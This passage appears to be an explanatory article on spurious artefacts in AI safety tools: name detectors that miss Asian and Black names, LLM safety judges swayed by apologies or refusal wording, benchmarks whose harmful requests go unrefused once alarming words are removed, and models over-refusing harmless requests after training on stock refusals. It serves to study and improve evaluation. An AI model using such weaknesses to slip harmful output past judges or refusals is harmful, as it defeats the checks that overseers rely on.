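Google's service had by far the largest gaps. The gaps were less consistent for the other services. Amazon's service missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than White names in the mortgage data but less often in the New York data. In another comparison, it missed Black names slightly less often than White names, but that set had only 20 Black names.

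Mansfield and colleagues matched the two groups in the mortgage data by how common the names are in the United States, so rarity in the population can't explain the gap. Rarity in the training data could still explain it, but Amazon and Google don't disclose what data they trained their systems on.

Some of the gap arises because certain names are very short or are also ordinary words. Nearly all the Asian names that the detectors missed most often have two letters, such as "My", "In" and "Do". Across all groups, the detectors missed 42% of names that are also ordinary words or place names, compared with 24% of other names. But at almost every length, they missed Asian names more often than White and Hispanic ones. They also missed "Blessing", a name associated with Black Americans, far more often than "Joy", although both are ordinary English words.

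Xiao and colleagues also changed the training data. They first filled their hospital notes with names from 16 sets that vary in gender, ethnicity, popularity and decade, which produced 116,160 mentions. On average, the nine detectors found Asian names of medium popularity less often than very rare White names, each of which was given to only five American babies in the 2000s.

The gap between groups here is the average absolute difference between each group's recall and the overall recall. If four groups of equal size have recalls of 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92, the overall recall is 0.95 and the gap is (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.03) / 4 = 0.02. Philter, which uses only rules, had almost no gap between ethnic groups, but only 23% of its flags were right. NeuroNER, a network trained on the 2014 i2b2 notes, had a high recall of 0.944 but the largest ethnic gap, 0.045.

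Next, they fine-tuned spaCy's model and NeuroNER on 1,000 of the i2b2 notes. In one version they filled the notes with 160 popular names, and in the other with 160 names drawn evenly from the 16 sets. They tested the resulting models on names that appeared in neither version.

| Detector | Further training | Recall | Gap by ethnicity | Gap by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroNER | None | 0.953 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
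| NeuroNER | Popular names | 0.865 | 0.065 | 0.118 |
| NeuroNER | Diverse names | 0.978 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| spaCy | None | 0.623 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| spaCy | Popular names | 0.737 | 0.094 | 0.127 |
| spaCy | Diverse names | 0.950 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

This is the best evidence that detectors learn a shortcut from the names in their training data, because the versions differed only in the names. Training on popular names made NeuroNER miss names that it had previously found. The context still gave the same clues, so the network must have come to rely more on what a typical name looks like. When Wikipedia articles replaced the medical notes, popular names widened the popularity gap to more than 0.32 for both detectors.

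The diverse names had an advantage because they came from the same 16 sets as the test names. The detectors may have learned the spelling patterns of those groups instead of learning to use context better. A test on names from groups absent from training would help distinguish these two explanations. Even so, the remedy takes little effort and worked for two quite different detectors.

Recent detectors still miss names in real documents. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested several on case files, as part of research on removing signs of race before prosecutors decide on charges. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the cases, Presidio in 71.3%, and GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool run here with GPT-5.4, in 22.8%. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing tool, bc2.

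These figures look worse than the recall scores above partly because a single miss makes the whole case count as a failure. If a file mentions 20 names and the errors are independent, a detector that finds 95% of names will miss at least one in 64% of such files. But the per-case measure is more relevant to someone whose name stays in the file. It isn't clear from the figures whether the missed names were unfamiliar, oddly written or had little context around them.

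### From synthetic training data to real messages

Few published tests measure how well a detector trained only on synthetic data works on real messages. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes one. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove personal data from English and Japanese messages to its AI agent, but did not want to train a detector on its users' data. Language models therefore generated the training texts, and only the final test used real messages.

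Goodfire ran each message through Llama-3.1-8B and trained probes to label every token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or none of these. Some probes used the model's raw activations, and others used features from a sparse autoencoder. All did worse on real messages than on synthetic ones, but the raw-activation probes lost much more recall. Those probes had probably learned patterns in the synthetic texts that real users' messages lack. The real messages also varied more in length and format and had a different mix of personal data, which may also have contributed to the drop.

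The result calls for some caution because Goodfire's business is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and sparse autoencoders are one of the field's main methods. In Goodfire's own report, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the sparse-autoencoder probes when detections had to have the exact boundaries and beat them when detecting half of an item was enough. Goodfire recommends probes mainly because developers can easily add new categories without retraining a whole model, and Rakuten deployed them.

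Other researchers have found little benefit from sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets. The average AUC fell slightly when researchers could choose the sparse-autoencoder probes as well as the ordinary ones. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the sparse-autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations. Fomin's probes for malicious prompts also scored lower with sparse-autoencoder features.

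Goodfire suggests several reasons for this conflict, including its smaller autoencoder, the larger shift from synthetic to real text, the labelling of single tokens instead of whole prompts, and the Japanese messages. The last reason has some support, because on English-only synthetic data its sparse-autoencoder probes did not outperform the raw-activation probes, which fits the findings of Kantamneni and colleagues. It is too early to conclude that sparse autoencoders protect detectors from artefacts in general.

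Goodfire also found that prompting Llama-3.1-8B to find the personal data itself gave an F1 of only 51%, compared with 96% for the best probe on the same model. In Wang and colleagues' work on malicious prompts, asking the model directly worked better than probing it. The tasks are different, and a small model asked to list exact pieces of text can fail through poor formatting as well as poor recognition. Goodfire says the features behind its probes are easy to interpret, but it has not published them, so outsiders can't check whether the probes rely on form, context or familiar names.

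## What language-model judges treat as signs of safety

LLM judges aren't trained on a dedicated toxicity dataset, but they can learn the same misleading patterns from their general training. The usual way of checking judges tends to hide these patterns.

### Where the patterns come from

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is abusive, so the model can learn that certain group names often appear near insults, as Jigsaw's early classifiers did from Wikipedia comments. Filtering, sometimes with Perspective, changes how much abuse is in the training text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes one small open model, OLMo 1B, as trained on minimal toxic data. It isn't clear how much the amount of abuse in pretraining affects how a model judges toxicity.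 *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared models pretrained with different shares of text from the forum 4chan, and their scores stayed broadly stable on a set of benchmarks that included recognising toxic statements. Those scores measure accuracy, so they don't show which clues the models used.

Language-model judges may also learn to associate refusal language with safety from their own safety training. Developers train chatbots on examples of refusals, many of which open with the same few sentences. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained on these stock refusals turned down more harmless requests that merely sound harmful than models trained only on the explanations for refusing. Using 15 different phrasings reduced the difference but did not remove it. The experiment measured the models' own refusals, not their verdicts on other models' answers. Still, a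 model that has learned this association could apply it when judging, much as some guard models apparently do.

The third route is the human-labelled set that developers use to validate a judge. They compare the verdicts of several models or prompts with the human labels and keep the combination of model and prompt that agrees best. This selection doesn't change the models themselves, but if most safe answers in the set contain an apology, it favours a judge that treats apologies as a sign of safety.

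### 87.5% accuracy from apologies alone

Suppose the validation set has 100 safe answers and 100 unsafe ones, and 80 of the safe answers and five of the unsafe ones contain an apology. A judge that labels an answer safe only if it contains an apology would classify 80 safe answers and 95 unsafe ones correctly, giving an accuracy of 87.5% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.75.

A judge that calls answers safe only when they contain an apology misjudges the 20 safe answers without an apology and the five unsafe answers with one. A judge that assessed the content and made 25 unrelated mistakes would be just as accurate, and only those 25 answers would reveal the difference. Agreement with humans therefore can't show that a judge understands safety. *Safer or Luckier?*, by Hongyu Chen and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of the AI company Cohere, argues this with a similar example.

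The judge's accuracy would also fall if chatbots apologised less, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that newer OpenAI and Anthropic models do apologise less when they refuse. If only 20 of the safe answers contained an apology and the unsafe answers stayed the same, the judge's accuracy would be 57.5%.

Some researchers still use tools much like this imaginary judge. *SafeSteer* (2026), a paper on a safety-training method, uses a keyword check that counts a response as a refusal if it contains "I apologize", "unethical" or any of about 16 other phrases. It also uses a language-model judge, with instructions not to count an answer as a refusal if it gives the substance of what was requested.

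### Five superficial features

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Command R families, all released in 2023 or 2024. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about toxicity, misinformation, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. Five chatbots answered the prompts, giving 2,303 pairs of answers. For each pair, human annotators and the judges chose the safer answer or called a tie.

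The researchers then varied five features they considered irrelevant to safety: an apology at the start, an invented source, a closing offer of more help, longer wording, and the order in which the judge saw the two answers.

In the tie test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that differed only in one of these features, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons where the judge chose the altered copy minus the percentage where it chose the original. A judge that chose the apologetic copy 70 times in 100, the original 10 times and a tie 20 times would score +60. A judge that chose the two versions equally often would score zero, even if it never chose a tie.

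The model-comparison test is closer to how developers use judges. The judge compared answers from two different chatbots, and the researchers recorded how often each chatbot won. They then added a feature to all of one chatbot's answers and measured the change in its win rate, in percentage points. Positive numbers in this table mean that the judge favoured the apology or the answer it saw first:

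| Judge | Apology, tie test | Apology, model comparison | Order, model comparison | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −23 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +4 | 66% |
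| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 | 68% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −1 | 65% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |

Apologies had a far larger effect in the tie test than in the model comparison, because the two answers in the tie test differ only in the apology. In the model comparison, the answers also differ in content, which usually decides the verdict. The tie test is therefore good for detecting whether a judge reacts to apologies, but it overstates how much they distort a real ranking of chatbots.

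The second test probably exaggerates the bias too, because it adds an apology to every answer from one chatbot. If one chatbot apologised in 30 more answers per hundred than its rival, and the effect were proportional, GPT-4 Turbo's bias would be about 4.5 points instead of 15. That could still reverse the order of two chatbots with similar scores.

An apology arguably isn't entirely superficial, since it slightly changes what the answer says. A reader could defend calling the apologetic copy a little safer, but hardly choosing it almost every time. The case is stronger for invented sources, since a fake reference arguably makes a false claim more harmful. Invented sources lowered a chatbot's win rate by up to eight points, while longer wording and closing offers changed win rates by no more than two.

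The order of the answers affected model comparisons even more than apologies did. Developers can cancel much of the order effect by running every comparison in both orders, but the effect of apologies has no equally simple fix.

Command R was the only judge with a clear preference against apologies, and the researchers don't explain why. Apologies had almost no effect on the judgments of Command R Plus, a larger model from the same company. If apologies were real evidence of safety, capable judges should at least tend to favor them, so these differences probably come from details of each model's training.

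Larger models in the comparison weren't consistently better judges. The smaller Llama, Claude, Mistral and Command models were affected more by apologies than the larger versions but, except for Claude, were affected less by the order of the answers. Models that agreed more with humans weren't necessarily more robust either. Command R Plus was the least affected by apologies over the two tests, but it tied for the lowest agreement with humans. Some of the disagreement may arise because the annotators were trained in detail on what counted as safe and the judges weren't.

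Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. The best jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. It was much more robust than a typical single judge and agreed with humans 70% of the time, but apologies and order still affected it. Judging by the table, Sonnet and Llama lean in opposite directions on order, so their biases can cancel out, but both favour apologies and together they form a majority. The researchers chose the jurors using results from the same tests, so the jury might do less well on new data.

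### Newer judges

In the most direct follow-up, *Style Over Substance* (2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from public records of attacks on chatbots. They added sentences that changed the tone or framing but left the original reply intact. Eight judges labelled each version as safe or unsafe. The table below gives the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe" when the researchers added refusal language to a harmful reply. The last column shows how often a judge's verdicts differed when it labelled the same text repeatedly.

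| Judge | Changed to "safe" | Disagreed with itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, stricter instructions | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The eighth judge was a simple keyword program. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are guard models. GPT-4o mini, the only judge that also appears in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, was again sensitive to refusal language, while most of the others barely reacted to it. Llama Guard 4 was instead sensitive to one type of framing, which changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts on harmful replies. Sentences that changed only the tone, without adding a claim, had small effects on every judge.

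The second row is encouraging because the researchers got that improvement without retraining the model. Under the original instructions, the judge was already supposed to assess content instead of tone. Under the stricter ones, which were shorter, it only had to check whether specific, usable harmful content was present. This fits Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's suggestion that developers ask judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation.

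It is still too early to conclude that the problem has gone away. Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested small and mid-priced models, not the strongest ones, on replies from four old chatbots. They also had the models judge one reply at a time, and a small preference is less likely to change that kind of verdict than to decide a comparison between two similar replies.

In newer tests, judges have also treated real refusals as safe when they may not be. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined tests for social bias, in which refusing to help can itself be the harm. Two of its four language-model judges flagged most replies of any kind. The other two distinguished between replies and generally rated refusals as unbiased.

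### Test sets full of alarming words

Judges see the user's request as well as the answer, and the requests in safety test sets also have artefacts. Researchers use two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, to measure how often chatbots comply. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that both overuse alarming words and phrases, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". They argue that people with bad intentions rarely state them so openly.

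The requests also repeat one another. In AdvBench, more than 45% of the 520 requests were nearly identical to another one. Golchin and Wetter had 207 left after removing duplicates by a somewhat looser standard. A chatbot that handles one common type of request well therefore gets credit for it many times.

They then tested ten chatbots on the original requests and on versions without the alarming language that were meant to keep the same harmful purpose. They did the same with a third collection, StrongREJECT. The table shows the average share of requests that received a harmful answer:

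| Test set | Original requests | Without alarming language |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

A low score on the original requests thus shows mainly that a chatbot refuses people who openly state a harmful purpose, and is weak evidence of how it would respond to people who leave that purpose unstated.

We can't attribute the whole increase to alarming words, because the new versions also differed from the originals in other ways. GPT-5.1 both wrote the new versions and judged the answers, so if it misunderstood what counts as the same harmful purpose, that could have affected both steps. But the gap would disappear only if GPT-5.1 were wrong about most of the answers it called harmful.

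These chatbots were answering requests rather than judging, but a judge validated on the same test sets could reach high accuracy by reacting to the same words. Wang and colleagues' probes similarly relied on the phrasing of AdvBench. Even the robust judges in *Style Over Substance* may have relied on such wording, because their test replies came from JailbreakBench, which draws on AdvBench and HarmBench. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that judges were more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on unsafe financial advice. Alarming vocabulary could be part of the reason, although financial advice also takes more expertise to assess.

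### Does a judge follow the definition it gets?

A judge's prompt usually includes a definition of what counts as unsafe. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether that definition matters for 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Removing the definition barely changed the judges' accuracy. They apparently relied on a boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training and that happened to match the definition well.

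The researchers then changed the definition. Under one version, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral questions about sensitive subjects were unsafe. On prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5% on average. When the researchers kept the same rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The judges could evidently follow the rules, so the words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to have triggered what they learned in training.

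In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found judges much easier to influence. They gave four recent models records of what AI agents had done, together with a strict or a lenient policy. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. However, the researchers had deliberately included many records on which human annotators disagreed. Judges may follow a new policy on such borderline cases but, on clear cases, still ignore one that contradicts their training.

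Following the policy closely also made judges sensitive to its wording. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal variation. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, showed no change beyond its normal variation.

### What counts as a privacy violation

The definition matters especially for personal data, because people disagree about what is private. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's five subjects don't include privacy, so their results don't show how apologies affect verdicts on it. A guard model or judge that covers privacy needs a category that defines which information counts as private and what someone must do with it to break the rule.

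Existing lists of risks differ in how they cover leaks of personal information. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares its own entry for such leaks with those in other frameworks. It finds an exact equivalent in four of them, including the MIT Repository. Its match in guidance from the US standards institute NIST is a broader area called "Data Privacy", and in the EU's AI Act it finds only a narrower provision on confidentiality attacks.

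Laws also differ on which information deserves special protection. *PrivacySkills* (2026) compares the laws of the EU, California, Brazil and China. All four give extra protection to health and biometric data, but only some do so for precise location, financial accounts, the content of messages and account credentials. Suppose a chatbot tells a user which street a named courier is on right now. A judge should pass the answer if its definition contains only the categories that all four laws single out, but flag it if the definition also lists precise location. The narrower definition would be a poor guide to legality, since these laws also protect ordinary personal data.

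The source of the information can also matter. A chatbot's answer might contain a private home address because the user typed it earlier in the conversation or because the chatbot reproduced it from its training data. The Eticas taxonomy lists these as separate mechanisms and classes the second as a serious failure even when it happens much less often, because the user doesn't know the exposure is possible. A definition that prohibits any private address in an answer covers both cases, while one that prohibits only revealing memorised data covers just the second. A judge that sees only the answer can't apply the narrower definition.

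A message can be ambiguous even when the categories are clear. "I'm at the clinic every Tuesday" could reveal an illness or describe a job. *What should AI forget?* (2026) tested how well models could sort 1,300 messages into categories of sensitive information. Where the human annotators were unanimous, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on messages inside and outside a category) of 0.971, and GPT-5.6 Luna had 0.965. Where the annotators were split, the scores fell to 0.660 and 0.664, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Because those messages have no agreed answer, the lower scores partly reflect ambiguity about which categories apply.

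In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), 677 people and 13 language models rated how private various texts were. The people generally agreed little with one another, yet the models could accurately reproduce an overall human view. A judge could therefore score well against average ratings and still clear details that many of a company's users would want to keep private.

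## Testing for artefacts and correcting the data

An audit can establish whether a pattern predicts the label in the training data by counting. It also has to test whether the model relies on that pattern, because a model can ignore an artefact in its training data.

### Testing single words

Pointwise mutual information ranks words by how closely they are tied to a label, but it doesn't show whether the link could be due to chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose an ordinary significance test. Suppose that a word occurs in *n* texts and that a share *p̂* of these texts is toxic. If the word had no connection with the label, the expected share would be *p*₀, the share of toxic texts in the whole dataset. The test statistic is

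*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

If half the dataset is toxic and a word occurs in 400 texts, 60% of them toxic, *z* is 0.1 / 0.025 = 4. If the word occurs in only 40 texts, the same 60% gives a *z* of about 1.3. A word unrelated to the label would reach 1.3 about once in 10 times and 4 about once in 30,000.

A real vocabulary has so many words that some will score highly by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, so they divided their significance level of 1% by 28,000. This raises the threshold to a *z* of about 5. A word with a 60% share must occur in a little over 600 texts to reach it. The test also assumes that the texts are independent, so duplicates like the ones Ramponi and Tonelli removed from their Twitter data would inflate the result.

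The test finds common words with small but consistent links to a label, which rankings by PMI tend to miss. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest *z* for one of the three labels. To see whether such words affect a model's predictions, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. The model gave each label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words with the highest *z* for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They point out that a model may treat a word on its own differently from the same word in a sentence.

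They also show why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a word is equally common in toxic and harmless texts, but the collector discards each harmless text containing it with probability *r*. The toxic share of the collected texts with that word is then 1 / (2 − *r*), or 60% if *r* is one third. Collecting ten times as much text leaves the share at 60% and makes *z* about three times as large.

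The same test works for personal data if it counts values instead of texts. Suppose a dataset labels half of its street addresses as personal, but only 4 of the 40 that contain "Main St". The *z* is −5.1, so a detector could learn that addresses on Main Street are safe to leave visible.

### Is a slur an artefact?

Gardner and colleagues argue that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because meaning comes from combining words. "Amazing" can appear in a scathing film review, so a competent reader wouldn't judge the review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if no single word gives any information about the label.

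One objection is that a slur is real evidence of abuse, even though some posts quote or reclaim it. Gardner and colleagues accept that using such correlations helps a system classify real texts accurately. Their claim is about how to test whether a machine understands language, which is not the purpose of a moderation filter. The claim applies even less well to personal data, since an email address is labelled as personal data mostly because of its form.

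A more useful question for a filter is how much the label would change if the word changed and the rest of the text stayed the same. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, estimated this for comments from Civil Comments:

| Word | Share of comments with the word that are toxic | Estimated effect of the word, in points |
|---|---|---|
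| "gay" | 66% | 22.3 |
| "racist" | 75% | 14.6 |
| "black" | 69% | 12.9 |
| "white" | 67% | 9.9 |
| "hate" | 68% | 5.8 |
| "you're" | 58% | 2.0 |
| "guys" | 58% | 0.1 |

"Guys" occurs more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones, but its estimated effect suggests that the word itself contributes nothing. "Gay" has the largest effect in the table, larger than "racist". Bansal and Sharma take this as a possible sign of biased annotators. The estimates depend on a model's prediction of how annotators would have labelled a comment with a different word, since the dataset rarely contains both versions. If annotators were biased, even a perfect estimate would only measure their bias, so someone still has to decide what the effect ought to be. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, used similar estimates to train a second classifier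 that sorts words into spurious and genuine.

Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, describe features that are relevant to abuse but not sufficient for it. Negative emotion, for example, is common in abuse, but people also use angry words to describe discrimination against them. By this standard, a classifier may take a slur into account but should not flag every text that contains one.

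### Looking inside the model

Attribution methods estimate what influenced a prediction. Some highlight words in the text being classified, while others retrieve the training examples that affected the prediction most. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses both approaches by highlighting words inside the influential training examples.

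One study trained BERT on 5,000 tweets from Davidson's 2017 dataset and examined the tweets it misclassified. The researchers ignored words from a hate speech lexicon because they considered those words real evidence. The most important remaining tokens were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". To check these, the researchers masked each one in the tweets that contained it. Masking "white" changed the prediction for 33.3% of those tweets, "you" for 13.6% and "!" for 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token.

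This is good evidence that the model used punctuation and ordinary pronouns. "White" and "trash" are harder to interpret, because together they form an insult. The method also needs validation texts that the model gets wrong because of the artefact. If exclamation marks predict toxicity as reliably in the validation texts as in the training data, they won't cause the mistakes that the search starts from.

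A person also has to interpret the highlighted words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted artefacts in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students identified 47% of them with the combined method, 32% with highlighting in the classified text and only 4% with the influential training examples alone.

Concept-based tests look for an idea that many different words can express. Nejadgholi and colleagues tested for descriptions of protected groups that use negative emotion words, such as "disgusting". They generated many such sentences and found the direction in a classifier's activations that separates them from random tweets. They then calculated how a tiny shift in that direction would change the abuse scores of 2,000 other tweets.

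The score rose for every tweet with both classifiers. With the one trained on the TweetEval dataset, it rose far more than it did for random directions, but with the one trained on Jigsaw's data, it rose no more than it did for random directions. The researchers then tested both classifiers on 140 hateful sentences and 140 objections to hate, such as "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting", and averaged each classifier's accuracy over all possible thresholds. The Jigsaw classifier averaged 60%, and the TweetEval classifier averaged 50%, which is chance level.

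A concept test requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't run it on a commercial service. It also covers only concepts that someone thought to define. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise using its scores to compare classifiers, and warn that finding no problem doesn't mean a classifier is sound.

### Tests built around known weaknesses

Functional tests only check a model's answers to short texts written for the purpose, so they need no access to the model itself. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is based on a review of earlier studies and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. It has 3,728 cases for 29 tests, 18 of hateful texts and 11 of harmless texts that resemble them. For instance, the harmless "I love immigrants" resembles the hateful "I hate immigrants".

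They tested Perspective, a commercial service called SiftNinja, and two BERT models, one trained on Davidson's 2017 data and the other on Founta's. These are some of the accuracy figures:

| Test | BERT, 2017 data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hatred of a group | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
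| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective recognised harmless swearing but flagged almost every sentence that denied or condemned hate. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate, but this doesn't show that it handles negation well, because it missed 91% of all the hateful cases. A classifier's score on harmless texts therefore means little without its score on their hateful counterparts.

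The two BERT models had the same design, so most of the differences between them probably come from their training data. On sentences that differ only in the group they mention, the model trained on the 2017 data correctly classified 34.9% of those about women and roughly 70% of those about other groups. The model trained on Founta's data did worst on sentences about disabled people, with 37.1% correct.

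These models date from 2020 and early 2021, so the scores are not a guide to current systems. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a test shows only that one weakness is absent. A developer could also train a model on similar sentences until it passes, without making it any better at classifying real posts.

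### Searching for artefacts automatically

All these methods depend on people to suggest or recognise a suspicious pattern. UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates that step:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test checks whether each pattern predicts a label, and a second test repeats the check on texts held back for this purpose.
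3. The system looks at texts where the pattern is present but the label it predicts is wrong, and checks whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and the system measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

On Civil Comments, UNMASK found ten patterns. Six contained identity terms, covering six of the eight groups that human annotators had labelled in the dataset. Others included interjections and frequent use of "you". The top ten ranked by PMI were all insults and covered none of the eight groups. The edits suggested that both BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten patterns, although removing one of them on its own had too small an effect on BERT.

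The last step makes this stronger evidence than a correlation. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the original label. But an edit rarely changes only one thing. If a text contains several patterns, the system removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. The system also can't find patterns that no short program can express, such as a topic or a writing style.

Requiring edits to keep the meaning can also hide a classifier's reliance on certain words, which could explain why UNMASK found no reliance in its sentiment test. An edit that must keep a review positive will usually replace a strongly positive word with another positive expression, so the prediction should barely change even if the classifier relies on positive words in general.

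### Changing what the data contains

The most direct remedy for an artefact is to collect the missing kind of text, as Dixon and colleagues did with harmless examples containing identity terms. This works best if the new texts resemble those the classifier will be used on and don't introduce new artefacts.

Counterfactual pairs give more control. An editor changes a text just enough to reverse its label, so that the suspicious word occurs with both labels. Suppose a word occurs in 100 texts, 60 of them toxic, and editors rewrite them all while keeping the word. If they reverse half the labels in each group, 50 of the rewritten texts are toxic and 50 are harmless. If they reverse every label, only 40 are toxic, so the word is now associated with harmless texts. Adding this second set to the originals would still balance the data, but only because the editors kept the word.

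In practice, editors often change the words that indicate the label. Gardner and colleagues examined edited versions of two datasets. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, the edits reversed the label 43% of the time for a typical word, and most of the significant links between words and labels disappeared. For film reviews, the edits reversed every label, but about as many links remained as before, probably because an editor who turns praise into criticism replaces "great" with "terrible", and both words remain linked to their usual labels.

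*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) uses a language model to write the counterfactual pairs. The method starts from the two-word phrases most closely tied to a label and changes the surrounding text so that the opposite label is correct. Several other models check the results. The method is for sentence pairs like those in SNLI, and for toxicity it would run into annotators' disagreements about what counts as toxic. A language model that writes all the edits may also leave traces of its style in them.

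Personal data is often easier to edit because the label can stay the same, as when one person's name replaces another's. Xiao and colleagues improved two detectors considerably by filling medical notes with more varied names. To make a pair with different labels, an editor can keep the digits and change the surrounding words so that an account number becomes a quantity.

In adversarial collection, people write texts designed to fool the current classifier, and developers train the next version on them. This produces abuse that a keyword search would miss, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell", from a dataset that Dinan and colleagues published in 2019. But the writers can create new artefacts. If they avoid swearing to fool the classifier, and the harmless texts still contain swearing, the absence of swearing becomes a sign of toxicity in the training data.

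Gardner and colleagues suggest using more writers, since one person's habits matter less in a larger group. Adding writers doesn't remove habits they share, including those they pick up from the instructions. To reduce shared habits, the researchers recommend giving writers pictures instead of text, or random words to include.

### Filtering, debiased training and relabelling

Many developers already have a flawed dataset and would rather repair it than collect another. Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared ways of doing this in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), on 86,000 tweets from Founta's dataset, 32,000 of them toxic. They used RoBERTa-large, a stronger model than those in most earlier toxicity research.

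The first approach, debiased training, uses a small model that learns to predict toxicity from only the known artefacts, such as a list of swear words or the estimated dialect of the tweet. The main model and the small model are trained together so that their combined prediction matches the label. When the small model already predicts the label correctly, the combined prediction improves less if the main model learns the same artefacts. The researchers discard the small model after training.

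The second approach was to filter the training data. AFLite removes examples that very simple classifiers get right. DataMaps trains a model and records its confidence in each example's correct label throughout training. It classes examples as easy if confidence stays high, hard if it stays low, and ambiguous if it varies. Each filter kept a third of the data, and Zhou and colleagues also trained on a random third for comparison.

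Their last approach was to relabel tweets, on the assumption that a tweet in African American English should have the same label as its translation into white-aligned English. They used GPT-3 to translate the dialect tweets labelled toxic, and changed a tweet's label to harmless if a classifier classified its translation as harmless. They changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

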